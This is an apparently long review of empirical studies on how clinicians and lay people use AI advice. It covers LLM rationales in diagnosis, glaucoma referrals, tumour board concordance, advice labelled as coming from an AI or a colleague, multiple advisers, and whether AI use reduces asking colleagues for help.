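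One apparent benefit of the LLM rationales was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a rationale and 0.08 without AI, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the AI was wrong, the rationales still improved the match for doctors, while the other displays worsened it. For lay people, the rationales worsened the match when the AI was wrong. A doctor whose confidence follows their accuracy can better judge which cases to take to a colleague, even if their own diagnoses are no better. However, this was one of many secondary results in a small sample, and no participant could consult a colleague.

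### Reasons given step by step

A radiology experiment published in 2026 seems to contradict the finding that doctors gain least from written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short history and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

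Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those without AI (by 12.2 points), those with the list (9.7 points) and those with the short answer (7.2 points). According to the paper, the reasoning helped them find and correct the LLM's mistakes.

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step advice, 30.6% of the short answers and 80% of the lists of five possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning was therefore better than the list at helping them reject a wrong diagnosis, but no better than a short answer. The paper suggests that a list of five discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility because it looks complete.

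Part of the 7.2-point advantage arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave the short answer (75%). A radiologist who copied every answer would have gained 5 points from this difference. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for the difference in accuracy. When they compared only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, although this restriction also removed many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

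When the AI's diagnosis was correct, the quality of its step-by-step reasoning mattered surprisingly little. Radiologists followed the diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94% when it was flawed. Accepting flawed reasoning for a correct diagnosis does not by itself harm the patient, but it would matter if the radiologist repeated the reasoning to a surgeon, who might use the flawed part to choose a treatment.

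### When the decision is a referral

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Breininger and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about the decision to refer a patient, the step before a consultation. Glaucoma is an eye disease that can destroy sight before the patient notices. The researchers asked 87 optometrists whether patients should see a glaucoma specialist within three months, within a year or not for now, and judged the answers by whether and when the real patients had needed surgery.

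Each optometrist judged five patients without AI and then five with each of three kinds of AI advice. The advice came with no explanation, with the names of the three inputs that contributed most according to SHAP, or with a scorecard showing how the patient's points added up. The scorecard was the model itself, so it was a faithful explanation by design. In every set of five, the AI was right about four patients.

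Optometrists' accuracy was 50.8% without AI and 59.9% with it, well below the AI's 80%. With the scorecard, they overstated urgency less often than without AI, which would spare specialists some unnecessary appointments, but they understated it about as often. They found the scorecard more useful than unexplained advice. However, they agreed with the AI more than 76% of the time, and neither kind of explanation changed how often they did so.

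Those figures give a rough measure of how well the optometrists told good advice from bad, if agreement means choosing the same one of the three options. In 100 decisions, at least 76 matched the AI's recommendation but only 60 were correct, so at least 16 of the matches were wrong. The AI made only 20 wrong recommendations. The optometrists therefore followed at least 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations (80%) and at most 60 of the 80 right ones (75%), so they were no more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice. They still did better with the AI than without it because most of its advice was right.

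### Accepting advice in part

Some studies measure whether professionals accept AI advice, which is easier than establishing whether they should. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about patients who might need blood products for an operation, before and after seeing AI advice. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or no explanation. This may be because a bar chart leaves the doctor to work out the medical reasons. But greater acceptance improves care only where the advice is good, and in the skin experiment the explanation that lay people found most convincing also did the most damage when the AI was wrong. The doctors' trust and satisfaction rose along with their acceptance, so those ratings don't show whether they were right to accept the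 advice either.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed images without AI, then with AI diagnoses, and finally with explanations in the terms dermatologists use and outlines of the relevant areas. Their confidence and their trust in the system rose with the explanations, but practice may have contributed because everyone saw the explanations last.

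Treatment decisions are harder to score, because there may be no agreed right answer and a doctor can accept some of the advice and reject the rest. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied such decisions with 24 intensive care clinicians and a real model for treating sepsis. For each patient, the model recommended an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The clinicians thought aloud as they treated four patients from past records, one without AI and three with progressively more detailed advice. The researchers had picked moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

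Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every case. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three took either all of it or none, depending on how sure they felt. The other twelve "negotiated", in the paper's term. They might accept the fluid but not the drug, or agree with both but change the dose. One planned to give the fluid first and add the drug a couple of hours later if the patient had not responded. Even this group made half of its decisions without influence from the AI.

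Explanations raised the clinicians' ratings of the AI's advice but hardly changed their treatment choices. They chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whether or not it came with an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no advice and matched it by coincidence. The study had too few clinicians to rule out a moderate effect of explanations. Some found the patient harder to treat after seeing the explanation, because they had to work out why the model had given weight to a kidney test when they would have looked at the pressure in the veins.

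The model sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended the treatment that had gone best for each group. The SHAP chart showed why the model had put a patient in a particular group, but not why that group should get more fluid. One clinician rejected the advice after failing to see why a low value on the kidney test should favour fluid over vasopressors, a reasonable question that the explanation did not address.

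Negotiation is close to what Pozzi and colleagues recommend for their imaginary Dr Parker, who settles on a short course of blood thinners, and it has the same weakness. The model estimated the value of particular combinations of fluid and drug, so a clinician who adopts half of one combination gives a treatment that neither the model nor the clinician's own training recommended. Delaying the drug by two hours is easier to defend, because the patient's response to the fluid provides new evidence.

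### Who gives an opinion first

Kempt and Nagel's rule requires the doctor to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested that order. Half of their participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's advice. The others saw the advice together with the photograph, decided, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

Final overall accuracy was about the same whether participants saw the AI's diagnosis first or made their own first, for both lay people and doctors. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first increased the share of deferential participants in most groups. The largest increase among doctors, 19 percentage points, was in the group with LLM rationales. But each group had only about 19 doctors, so that increase amounts to three or four people, and the definition of deference is questionable for this task. The researchers sensibly recommend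 that users commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but their evidence for this is weaker than the publicity suggests.

A 2026 trial partly conflicts with these findings. For *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compares a doctor's assessment of a case with its own. It lists where the two agree and disagree, criticises each diagnosis and then invites discussion. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the AI's assessment first. The other 43 answered first, when they could use reference works and search engines, and then consulted the AI.

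Two doctors marked the answers against a scoring scheme that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. When doctors consulted the AI second, their score on those two items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

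The AI scored about 87% on its own, so relying on it was usually right, and the trial did not plant wrong advice, which would have lowered the scores of participants who relied on it. The skin experiment suggests that early advice may do harm in the minority of cases where it is wrong. Before choosing when to show the advice, a hospital would need to know how common and how serious those cases are, which an average score does not show.

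The trial also found that doctors influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system with the case, and the system had instructions to ignore those answers while producing its own list of diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list nonetheless contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had gone first. Agreement between the doctor and the AI was then much weaker evidence than it appeared to be, because correlated errors make false agreement more likely.

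The two opinions were not independent in either order, because the doctor and the AI each influenced the other when they went first. Software could avoid both problems by recording the doctor's answer first and withholding it from the LLM until the LLM had finished, which would not affect the comparison of the two views.

It is less clear that the comparison caused the improvement. Everett and colleagues note that an earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 found no significant benefit, and they attribute the difference to their design. But no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4, and only 8% of its doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The difference may instead be that doctors had become better at using generative AI.

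### Why the results differ

In all the experiments, people with AI advice did better than people without it but no better than the AI alone.

| Experiment | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 69.7% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, doctors' first diagnosis | 11.5% | 33.0% | about 79% |
| Gomez and colleagues, optometrists | 50.8% | 59.9% | 80% |
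| Everett and colleagues, doctors | 75% | 82% or 85% | about 87% |

In the skin and glaucoma experiments, the researchers set the AI's accuracy by choosing the cases. In all four comparisons, the person and the AI also had much the same information about the patient. This removed the most obvious way for a doctor to improve on an AI, which is to know something the AI does not. Emanuel and his co-authors could cite the table in support of AI alone, but this limitation weakens that support.

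Much of the apparent disagreement about explanations comes from differences in the tasks studied. On a yes/no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. This makes it easy to reward people for resisting the AI and to detect when they defer to it. A doctor choosing among several hundred skin diseases can reject the AI's wrong answer and still get the case wrong. The contrast between misled lay people and resilient doctors therefore reflects a difference in task as well as expertise. The comparison between doctors and students is fairer, and it shows a smaller difference.

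Results also depend on which cases an experiment includes. If very little of the AI's advice is wrong, the most persuasive explanation will do best, because persuasion then mostly pushes people towards correct answers. The same explanation will look dangerous in an experiment that concentrates on wrong advice, such as that from the biased models in the JAMA study. Researchers can't apply either result directly to a clinic unless they know how often the AI is wrong there, and on which patients.

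### Cases without colleagues

The participants in these tests had to answer even when they were unsure. In practice, a primary care doctor who recognises one rash in nine from a photograph would examine the patient, ask some questions and perhaps send the picture to a dermatologist. Xu and colleagues asked their doctors whether they would refer the patient or order a biopsy, but their main results concern diagnosis and confidence. A wrong first guess might do the patient little harm if the doctor promptly makes a referral, while a doctor who guesses correctly but with misplaced confidence might not ask for help the next time.

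Eleven of the 24 intensive care clinicians mentioned bedside tests as a helpful next step. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluid, the clinician should go into the room, raise the patient's legs and use an ultrasound scanner to see how the circulation responded. This would settle the disagreement with new evidence, but in an experiment with fixed records, it counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.

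The tests also end once the participant has chosen an answer, so they do not measure what the participant would tell a colleague. A doctor might give the right diagnosis but repeat an invented reason for it, or reject a wrong diagnosis but mention it to the specialist anyway. Researchers could study this with a small addition to the same designs, in which the participant writes a message to a specialist after each case and a second professional decides from that message alone. If wrong advice misled the second professional more often when the first had read a fluent rationale, the explanation would have caused harm that the scores above do not measure.

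## Studies that set AI advice beside the advice of colleagues

Researchers have compared advice from AI with advice from colleagues in four ways. Some count how often an AI recommends what specialists recommended for the same patients. Some give professionals identical advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. Others add a second adviser to the first, and others put an AI into a group discussion. Most of these studies tested advice without explanations, and those that included explanations seldom compared the same advice with and without them.

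### Agreement with tumour boards and specialists

The oldest of these results come from Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments years before ChatGPT. *The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Park and Chae, 2023) compared Watson's recommendations with those of a seven-member tumour board in Daegu, South Korea, for 322 patients with stomach cancer whom the board had treated between 2015 and 2018. The two matched in 87% of cases, but in only 46% of the 48 cases at stage IV, the most advanced.

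In all 26 disagreements at stage IV, the board had chosen a combination of the drugs S-1 and cisplatin, which is common in Korea and Japan. Watson drew on data from an American cancer centre that did not use S-1, because American guidelines still classed it as experimental. The 46% therefore measures a difference between two countries' guidelines, not which treatment was better for these patients.

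Most later studies used LLMs. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 such studies, covering 3,845 patients. Newer GPT-4 models agreed with breast cancer boards on 80% to 94% of standard treatments, compared with 16% to 50% for older models. Agreement reached 93% for prostate cancer and 76% for lung cancer, but was only 20% to 60% for complex cases of sarcoma, a rare cancer of bone and soft tissue. The review suggests that agreement falls as cases become more complex, though the studies also differed in their models, prompts and scoring.

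These rates are largely out of date, because the studies appeared between 2023 and 2025 and more than half of the tests used OpenAI models from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1. Some disagreement may remain with better models, because boards sometimes knew facts that the prompt left out, such as that a patient was frail or that the hospital lacked a treatment. A better model can't guess these facts, though it can ask about them.

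Results from 2026 still vary. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compared the answers of several LLMs with 107 board decisions on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, and found agreement of roughly 60% to 70%. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases (72%), so if agreement meant naming the same type of treatment, a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with the board more often than the LLMs did.

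In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Gemini 2.5 with access to treatment guidelines agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, a medical model without that access. The difference could be due to the model, the guidelines or both. If an LLM matches a board mainly because both follow the same guidelines, its agreement does little to confirm the board's judgement of the individual patient.

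E-consults are close to the ordinary case of one doctor asking another for advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 40 real e-consults at Stanford, using the original questions with recent notes and laboratory results. Three internists judged whether each AI answer agreed with the specialist's. By majority vote, 20 of the 40 did. All three internists gave the same verdict in only 61% of cases.

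The AI's answers included a rationale and citations. Software split each answer into about 25 claims, and the specialist's reply did not address 49% of them. The internists said that their verdict usually depended on one or two claims, such as whether to start a drug. Where the two answers agreed, one internist preferred the AI's version 82% of the time and another only 13%. One of the internists noted that the specialists had considered the patient's insurance and had looked at heart tracings themselves, which the AI could not do. Wu and colleagues warn against assuming that the specialists' answers were the best possible care. Mayo Clinic's *AI eConsults with General eConsults within DOM*, a further comparison of AI-generated and ordinary e-consult notes, has finished enrolling but has no published results.

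In all of these comparisons, the specialists had decided without seeing the AI's advice. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran two small LLMs on an ordinary laptop and showed the LLMs' advice to a German hospital's tumour board after the board had decided on each of 17 patients. The ethics committee required this order, which Kempt and Nagel also recommend for a single doctor. The committee allowed the board to change a decision only if an LLM had raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged.

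This happened once, when one of the models, gemma-3-12b, flagged a secondary scan finding that nobody had followed up and the board added a further examination. With so few patients, the true rate of such changes could be as high as 29%. The model's contribution was valuable because the board's own recommendation lacked it, and a study that scored only agreement with the board could have counted it against the model.

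Board members judged the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings of gemma-3-12b and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss-20b. They also objected to some of the reasoning. In one case, an LLM justified radiotherapy only by what the surgeon had left behind, although the tumour's stage alone required it. The recommendation was sound, but a doctor who learned that reason might withhold radiotherapy from a later patient whose tumour was at the same stage but had been removed more completely.

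The results also depend heavily on what the researchers counted as agreement.

| Study and AI | What counted as agreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Chae, Watson | Watson recommended the board's choice | 73% |
| Park and Chae, Watson | Watson recommended it or listed it for consideration | 87% |
| Buhr and colleagues, gemma-3-12b | Same aim (cure or palliative care) | 94% |
| Buhr and colleagues, gemma-3-12b | Same first-line treatment, ranked first | 35% |
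| Buhr and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | Same aim (cure or palliative care) | 59% |
| Buhr and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | Same first-line treatment, ranked first | 41% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Most of three internists judged that the answers agreed | 50% |

Of the two German models, gemma-3-12b matched the board's aim far more often, yet it also drew more warnings of hazard.

### Why agreement is not correctness

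The same rate of agreement with a board can come from an AI that is as accurate as the board or from one that makes three times as many errors. Suppose each patient has one right treatment, the board finds it for 90 patients out of 100, and the AI agrees with the board on 80. If the board's ten errors all fall among the 20 disagreements, and the AI is right in those ten cases, the AI is also right for 90 patients. If the ten errors all fall among the agreements, the AI makes the same errors and is also wrong in all 20 disagreements, so it is right for only 70 patients.

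Many patients also have more than one reasonable treatment, and a board's choice partly reflects its hospital's habits. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) used a more informative design, comparing ChatGPT with both the board and the guidelines for 30 patients. This can identify cases where the AI differs from the board because the board departed from the guidelines, though someone must still judge whether the board had a good reason.

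Diagnoses are easier to score, because later findings often settle what was wrong with the patient. An April 2026 study in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, scored an OpenAI reasoning model this way on 76 real emergency patients. The Czech news channel ČT24 reports in *AI předčila lidské lékaře, diagnózu v praxi určila mnohem lépe, ukázal výzkum* that the model correctly diagnosed 51 of them (67.1%) at triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency and know least about them. The researchers did not tidy the records beforehand, so the model had to interpret the doctors' abbreviations.

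KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the model outperformed two experienced physicians overall. It also matched or beat GPT-4, which was used for many of the tumour board results, so those results probably understate what newer models can do. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told the station that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", but he doubted it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

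The hospital had already treated the patients in the study, and the model's advice did not affect their care, although ČT24 presents the study as AI working among the sick. The model worked from text alone. The study is strong evidence that an AI can give a better first opinion from the record than an experienced doctor. It does not test what happens when the doctor reads that opinion, or whether two doctors who discussed the case would have done as well.

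### The same advice under different labels

Professionals who trust a colleague more than an AI, or the reverse, may accept or reject the same advice depending on where they think it came from. Researchers can test this by changing only the advice's labelled source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) did so in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, with 222 physicians who were either radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Their study is the most useful of the labelling experiments for this subject because they also varied the explanation.

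Each physician saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. A label attributed the diagnosis to an AI or to an experienced radiologist, and some images had an annotation marking the problem. Two images had no annotation to vary, so the analysis covers the other six. Annotations improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7%. The radiologists' improvement of 3.4% could be due to chance.

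Across the whole sample, physicians did slightly better when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, although the difference was not statistically significant for either group alone. Radiologists were also about a third of a point more confident in their diagnoses, on a seven-point scale, when they believed an AI had advised them.

The annotated explanation may have helped more when it was labelled as coming from a human colleague than from an AI. It multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 under the human label and by about 1.3 under the AI label (2.30 × 0.57, using the study's estimates), but this difference could be due to chance.

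All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who accepted everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether physicians judged the advice well or simply followed it. When the AI is wrong, an annotation may do less harm than the written rationales in the skin experiment, because the physician can look at the marked spot. Testing this would require some annotations to mark the wrong place.

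*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a more recent randomised study that more closely resembles an actual consultation. Doctors on internal medicine faculties rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a specialist's, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a specialist.

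Treating advice from an AI and advice from a colleague alike makes sense only if the two are about equally reliable for the patient in question. If labeling advice as AI-generated makes so little difference, then telling a specialist that a colleague's suggestion came from an AI will probably not make the specialist more cautious. The specialist still needs to know the source, to avoid counting the AI's suggestion and the colleague's as two separate opinions.

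In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They could not tell AI advice from expert advice, and they favoured the advice that AI had actually written. Yet 93.55% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. This could reflect prejudice against AI, but the therapists guessed the source themselves, so some may have liked a piece of advice first and then concluded that an expert must have written it. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the source labels themselves.

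### Adding a second adviser

A doctor may get advice from an AI and then ask a colleague. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied this situation in *Does More Advice Help?*, using three experiments in which online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Neither the AI nor the second adviser gave reasons for their advice.

In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an answer from another worker, or "peer". Seeing a peer's answer reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. When peers usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. Participants' accuracy did not change significantly.

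Lu and colleagues point out that whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the two effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, a second opinion would improve decisions only where the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time (12 ÷ 18). In this study, it was right 75% of the time. Participants became less willing to follow the AI whenever the peer disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. They apparently took disagreement as a sign that the AI was unreliable, without working out who was mistaken.

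The peers were also poor advisers. The paper reports how often they agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, and because each question had two possible answers, those rates can be used to calculate how often the peers were right. The peers who agreed with the AI most were right on about 72% of reviews, the middle group on 52%, and those who agreed least on 42%, which is worse than chance. That their advice did not improve on the AI's is therefore unsurprising. We can infer little from these results about second opinions from specialists, such as a dermatologist advising a family doctor about a rash.

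The second experiment, with 516 people, attributed the same second opinions to either a peer or another AI. The stated source made no significant difference, much as in the study of internal medicine faculty. A hospital therefore could not assume that a second AI would have less influence than a colleague.

The third experiment had 336 participants. Those offered a second opinion saw it only if they asked, and most never did. Among the 31 who asked at least once and whose peers usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no such option. Underreliance did not rise significantly. This is the paper's most encouraging result for ordinary consultation, where the doctor chooses when to ask. But the researchers matched these 31 people with others afterwards, and people who ask for help may differ in ways that matching misses. The 31 were also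 only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (51% of the time) than when it was right (47%).

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasons might help people decide which adviser to believe. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people several advisers that all gave reasons. Their 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, predicted a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. In the main study, each person answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then revise the answer. Each AI was a simple prediction model that was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o turned the three factors that contributed most to each prediction into a short written explanation.

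With three AIs instead of one, average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and typical accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Using three had no significant effect on predictions of reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs had made independent errors, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But all the models had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors.

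Whether the AIs agreed with one another mattered more. The table covers the three-AI panels and cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Majority right: person switched (all agree / one dissents) | Majority wrong: person kept own right answer (all agree / one dissents) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
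| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income, only about a fifth of the participants who had been right kept their answer, compared with well over half when one AI disagreed with the other two. One participant explained that when the AIs repeatedly offered a different view, "the majority seemed more correct". When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

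The researchers didn't choose which cases would divide the panel, so the divided cases may have been harder. Because every AI gave reasons, the experiment cannot show whether the reasons or the votes persuaded people. The pattern is still a warning for consultation. A junior doctor who hears the same wrong diagnosis from an AI, a second AI and a colleague who has consulted one of them is in much the same position as a participant facing a unanimous panel.

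### An AI in the group

Important decisions are often made in groups, in the hope that several people will catch what one would miss. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used AI advice to judge whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, although they were more confident when they overruled a wrong recommendation. This comparison does not show what explanations would have added.

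A group that has seen an AI's recommendation can be a weaker check on it than the group's size suggests. The German tumour board avoided this by finishing its own discussion before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Another remedy for inappropriate reliance on AI is to assign someone to object. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues gave this role to an LLM, which argued against the AI's recommendation in some groups and against the majority opinion in others. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise for making the groups' reliance more appropriate, usually without adding much to the workload participants reported.

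In the film review experiments, disagreement without reasons made people distrust right and wrong advice alike, so arguments could plausibly help a group tell the two apart. But the devil's advocate experiment did not compare objections with and without reasons. A devil's advocate also has to object when the recommendation is correct. Its reasons are then designed to sound plausible, like the skin cancer rationales that GPT-4V wrote for whatever diagnosis it received, and the group has to check them itself.

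*Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) went furthest by giving an AI a vote. Twenty English teachers in China worked in pairs, and each pair formed a committee with the AI to rank three student essays. All three members first assessed the essays separately, then presented their rankings, questioned one another for 15 minutes and voted. A trained model produced the AI's scores and explanations, while a hidden researcher chose which prepared questions and answers the AI would speak.

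The AI explained its scores by quoting sentences from the essays. The researchers chose this format after asking 42 teachers how they justify marks to colleagues, and 69% picked key sentences. A teacher can check such an explanation by rereading the sentence. But the software used SHAP to select sentences that raised or lowered the predicted score, and a template then described them as well or badly written, a judgement that did not come from the model. A sentence might raise the score merely because it resembles sentences in highly marked essays.

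The teachers thought the AI could make the decision fairer and more objective, but it remained a secondary member of the group. It could not follow the discussion or build on what others said. It offered to change its ranking only where its own scores were uncertain and the teachers disagreed with it, and it made the change only if both teachers accepted. The study had no committees without an AI for comparison, and it examined how the teachers worked together rather than how accurately they ranked the essays.

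Current LLMs can follow a conversation and answer an objection, so that part of the result is dated. But the trial by Everett and colleagues showed that an LLM often repeats a doctor's diagnoses after seeing them. The rigid AI at least gave the teachers its own ranking. In a committee with three votes, an AI that adapts to the discussion may instead repeat the view of whoever spoke first, which would give that view two votes.

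## Studies of whether people who use AI ask colleagues less

A colleague can correct an AI's mistake only if someone asks them. In surveys and experiments, office workers say AI makes them less likely to ask colleagues. Records of what people do are harder to interpret, and few of the studies involve doctors.

### What people say they would do

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with written scenarios. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) recruited 248 American office workers online, all of whom used AI at work at least a few times a week. Each read about ten short scenarios in which they had to prepare part of a presentation due that day while a colleague worked on another part. In most scenarios they used AI, and in one or two they worked without it. After each scenario, they rated on a five-point scale whether they would value, seek and use the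 colleague's feedback. The average of the three ratings measured help-seeking.

Help-seeking was 0.24 points lower in the scenarios with AI. Willingness to involve Sam in the task at all, measured separately, fell by about the same amount. The drop in help-seeking varied by task.

| Task | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Thinking of ideas for new products | −0.41 |
| Improving a draft | −0.26 |
| Checking that one's view of a past project is reasonable | −0.17 (could be due to chance) |
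| Looking up competitors' products | −0.12 (could be due to chance) |

A second opinion can resemble either of the middle tasks. A doctor who doubts their reading of a case wants to know if it is reasonable, and a doctor with a treatment plan wants someone to improve it. The experiment gives clear evidence of a drop only for the second task.

Help-seeking did not differ significantly by whether the AI helped with the task or did all of it, or by whether it could read the company's internal documents. But it was 0.31 points lower when the worker used the AI privately than when colleagues could see the conversation. Private and shared use were about equally common, so help-seeking must have been roughly 0.39 points below the no-AI level with private use and 0.09 points below it with shared use. Participants explained that a colleague who could see the conversation would already know the background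 and would see that the worker had tried. But a shared conversation also shows the colleague the problem before the worker asks, which removes much of what makes asking hard.

Chow and colleagues suggest that AI makes people feel less need for help, because once the task looks finished, asking a colleague seems less worth the interruption and embarrassment. Some participants gave this reason in their comments, but the experiment did not measure perceived need, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Participants also saw scenarios both with and without AI, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

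The paper describes junior staff's relationships with colleagues as more vulnerable because junior staff scored about half a point below managers on help-seeking. That comparison included only 21 managers and used only the scenarios with AI, so junior staff might have scored lower without AI too.

The main limitation for medicine is that Sam was a peer with the same background knowledge. Doctors usually consult specialists because specialists know more, and an AI may be a poorer substitute for a specialist than for Sam.

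Chow and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that propose other mechanisms. Zhai and Qu found that people who sought help from AI instead of a colleague felt more autonomous and less indebted, which led them to seek more help from AI. Yu, Zhang and Wang (2026) surveyed service employees in China and found that those who worked more with AI asked for less help. The researchers linked this to a feeling of having enough resources to do the job, but their survey can't rule out that people who already feel self-sufficient tend to use AI more.

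Fear of embarrassment also affects whether people ask AI or a colleague. In *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, the researcher Zhao summarizes a survey of more than 400 people new to their jobs. Those who most wanted to avoid looking incompetent tended to ask AI, while those who wanted to prove their competence tended to ask colleagues. Someone who fears looking incompetent may be capable, but a hospital trainee who has this fear and also lacks the necessary skills would be asking a chatbot, where no senior doctor would notice the problem.

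Workers also report asking colleagues less. Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker* cites an internal report by the AI company Anthropic, whose staff increasingly ask its Claude chatbot what they once asked each other. One engineer found it "sad that I 'need' them less now". Yet TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions they previously have asked* cites a SurveyMonkey poll in which 77% of respondents wanted more chances to brainstorm with colleagues, the activity for which AI reduced help-seeking most in the experiment.

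### What the records show

In the largest study of recorded behaviour, Microsoft's *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave Copilot, an AI tool built into email, documents and meetings, to a random half of 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Over six months, access to Copilot reduced time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. Time in meetings did not change significantly.

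People who spend less time on email may still ask colleagues just as many questions. Copilot summarises long threads and drafts replies, so people could have exchanged the same messages faster, and the researchers could not see what any message said. The study also ran in 2023 and 2024, when the typical participant had only one close coworker with the tool. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which also describes a large Microsoft field experiment, suggests that people might meet more, because a team may move more of its work into meetings if AI notes make them more useful.

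Many journals require a statement of what each author did. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, analysed these statements for 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT was released, fewer authors shared each task than expected from the earlier trend, especially in forming ideas, carrying out the research and writing. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before.

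If two authors no longer analyse the data together, neither routinely checks the other's work. This is some evidence that people now do alone what they used to do jointly. But the statements do not show who used AI, and a before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed in those years. Each author also took on a narrower range of tasks, so they still needed one another for the rest of the paper.

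*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment that logged messages between partners working on a joint task. People paired with an AI sent more messages than people paired with each other. A larger share of their messages was about the task, and a smaller share was personal. Replacing a colleague with an AI may therefore increase discussion of a problem but remove the small talk in which a doctor might mention another patient.

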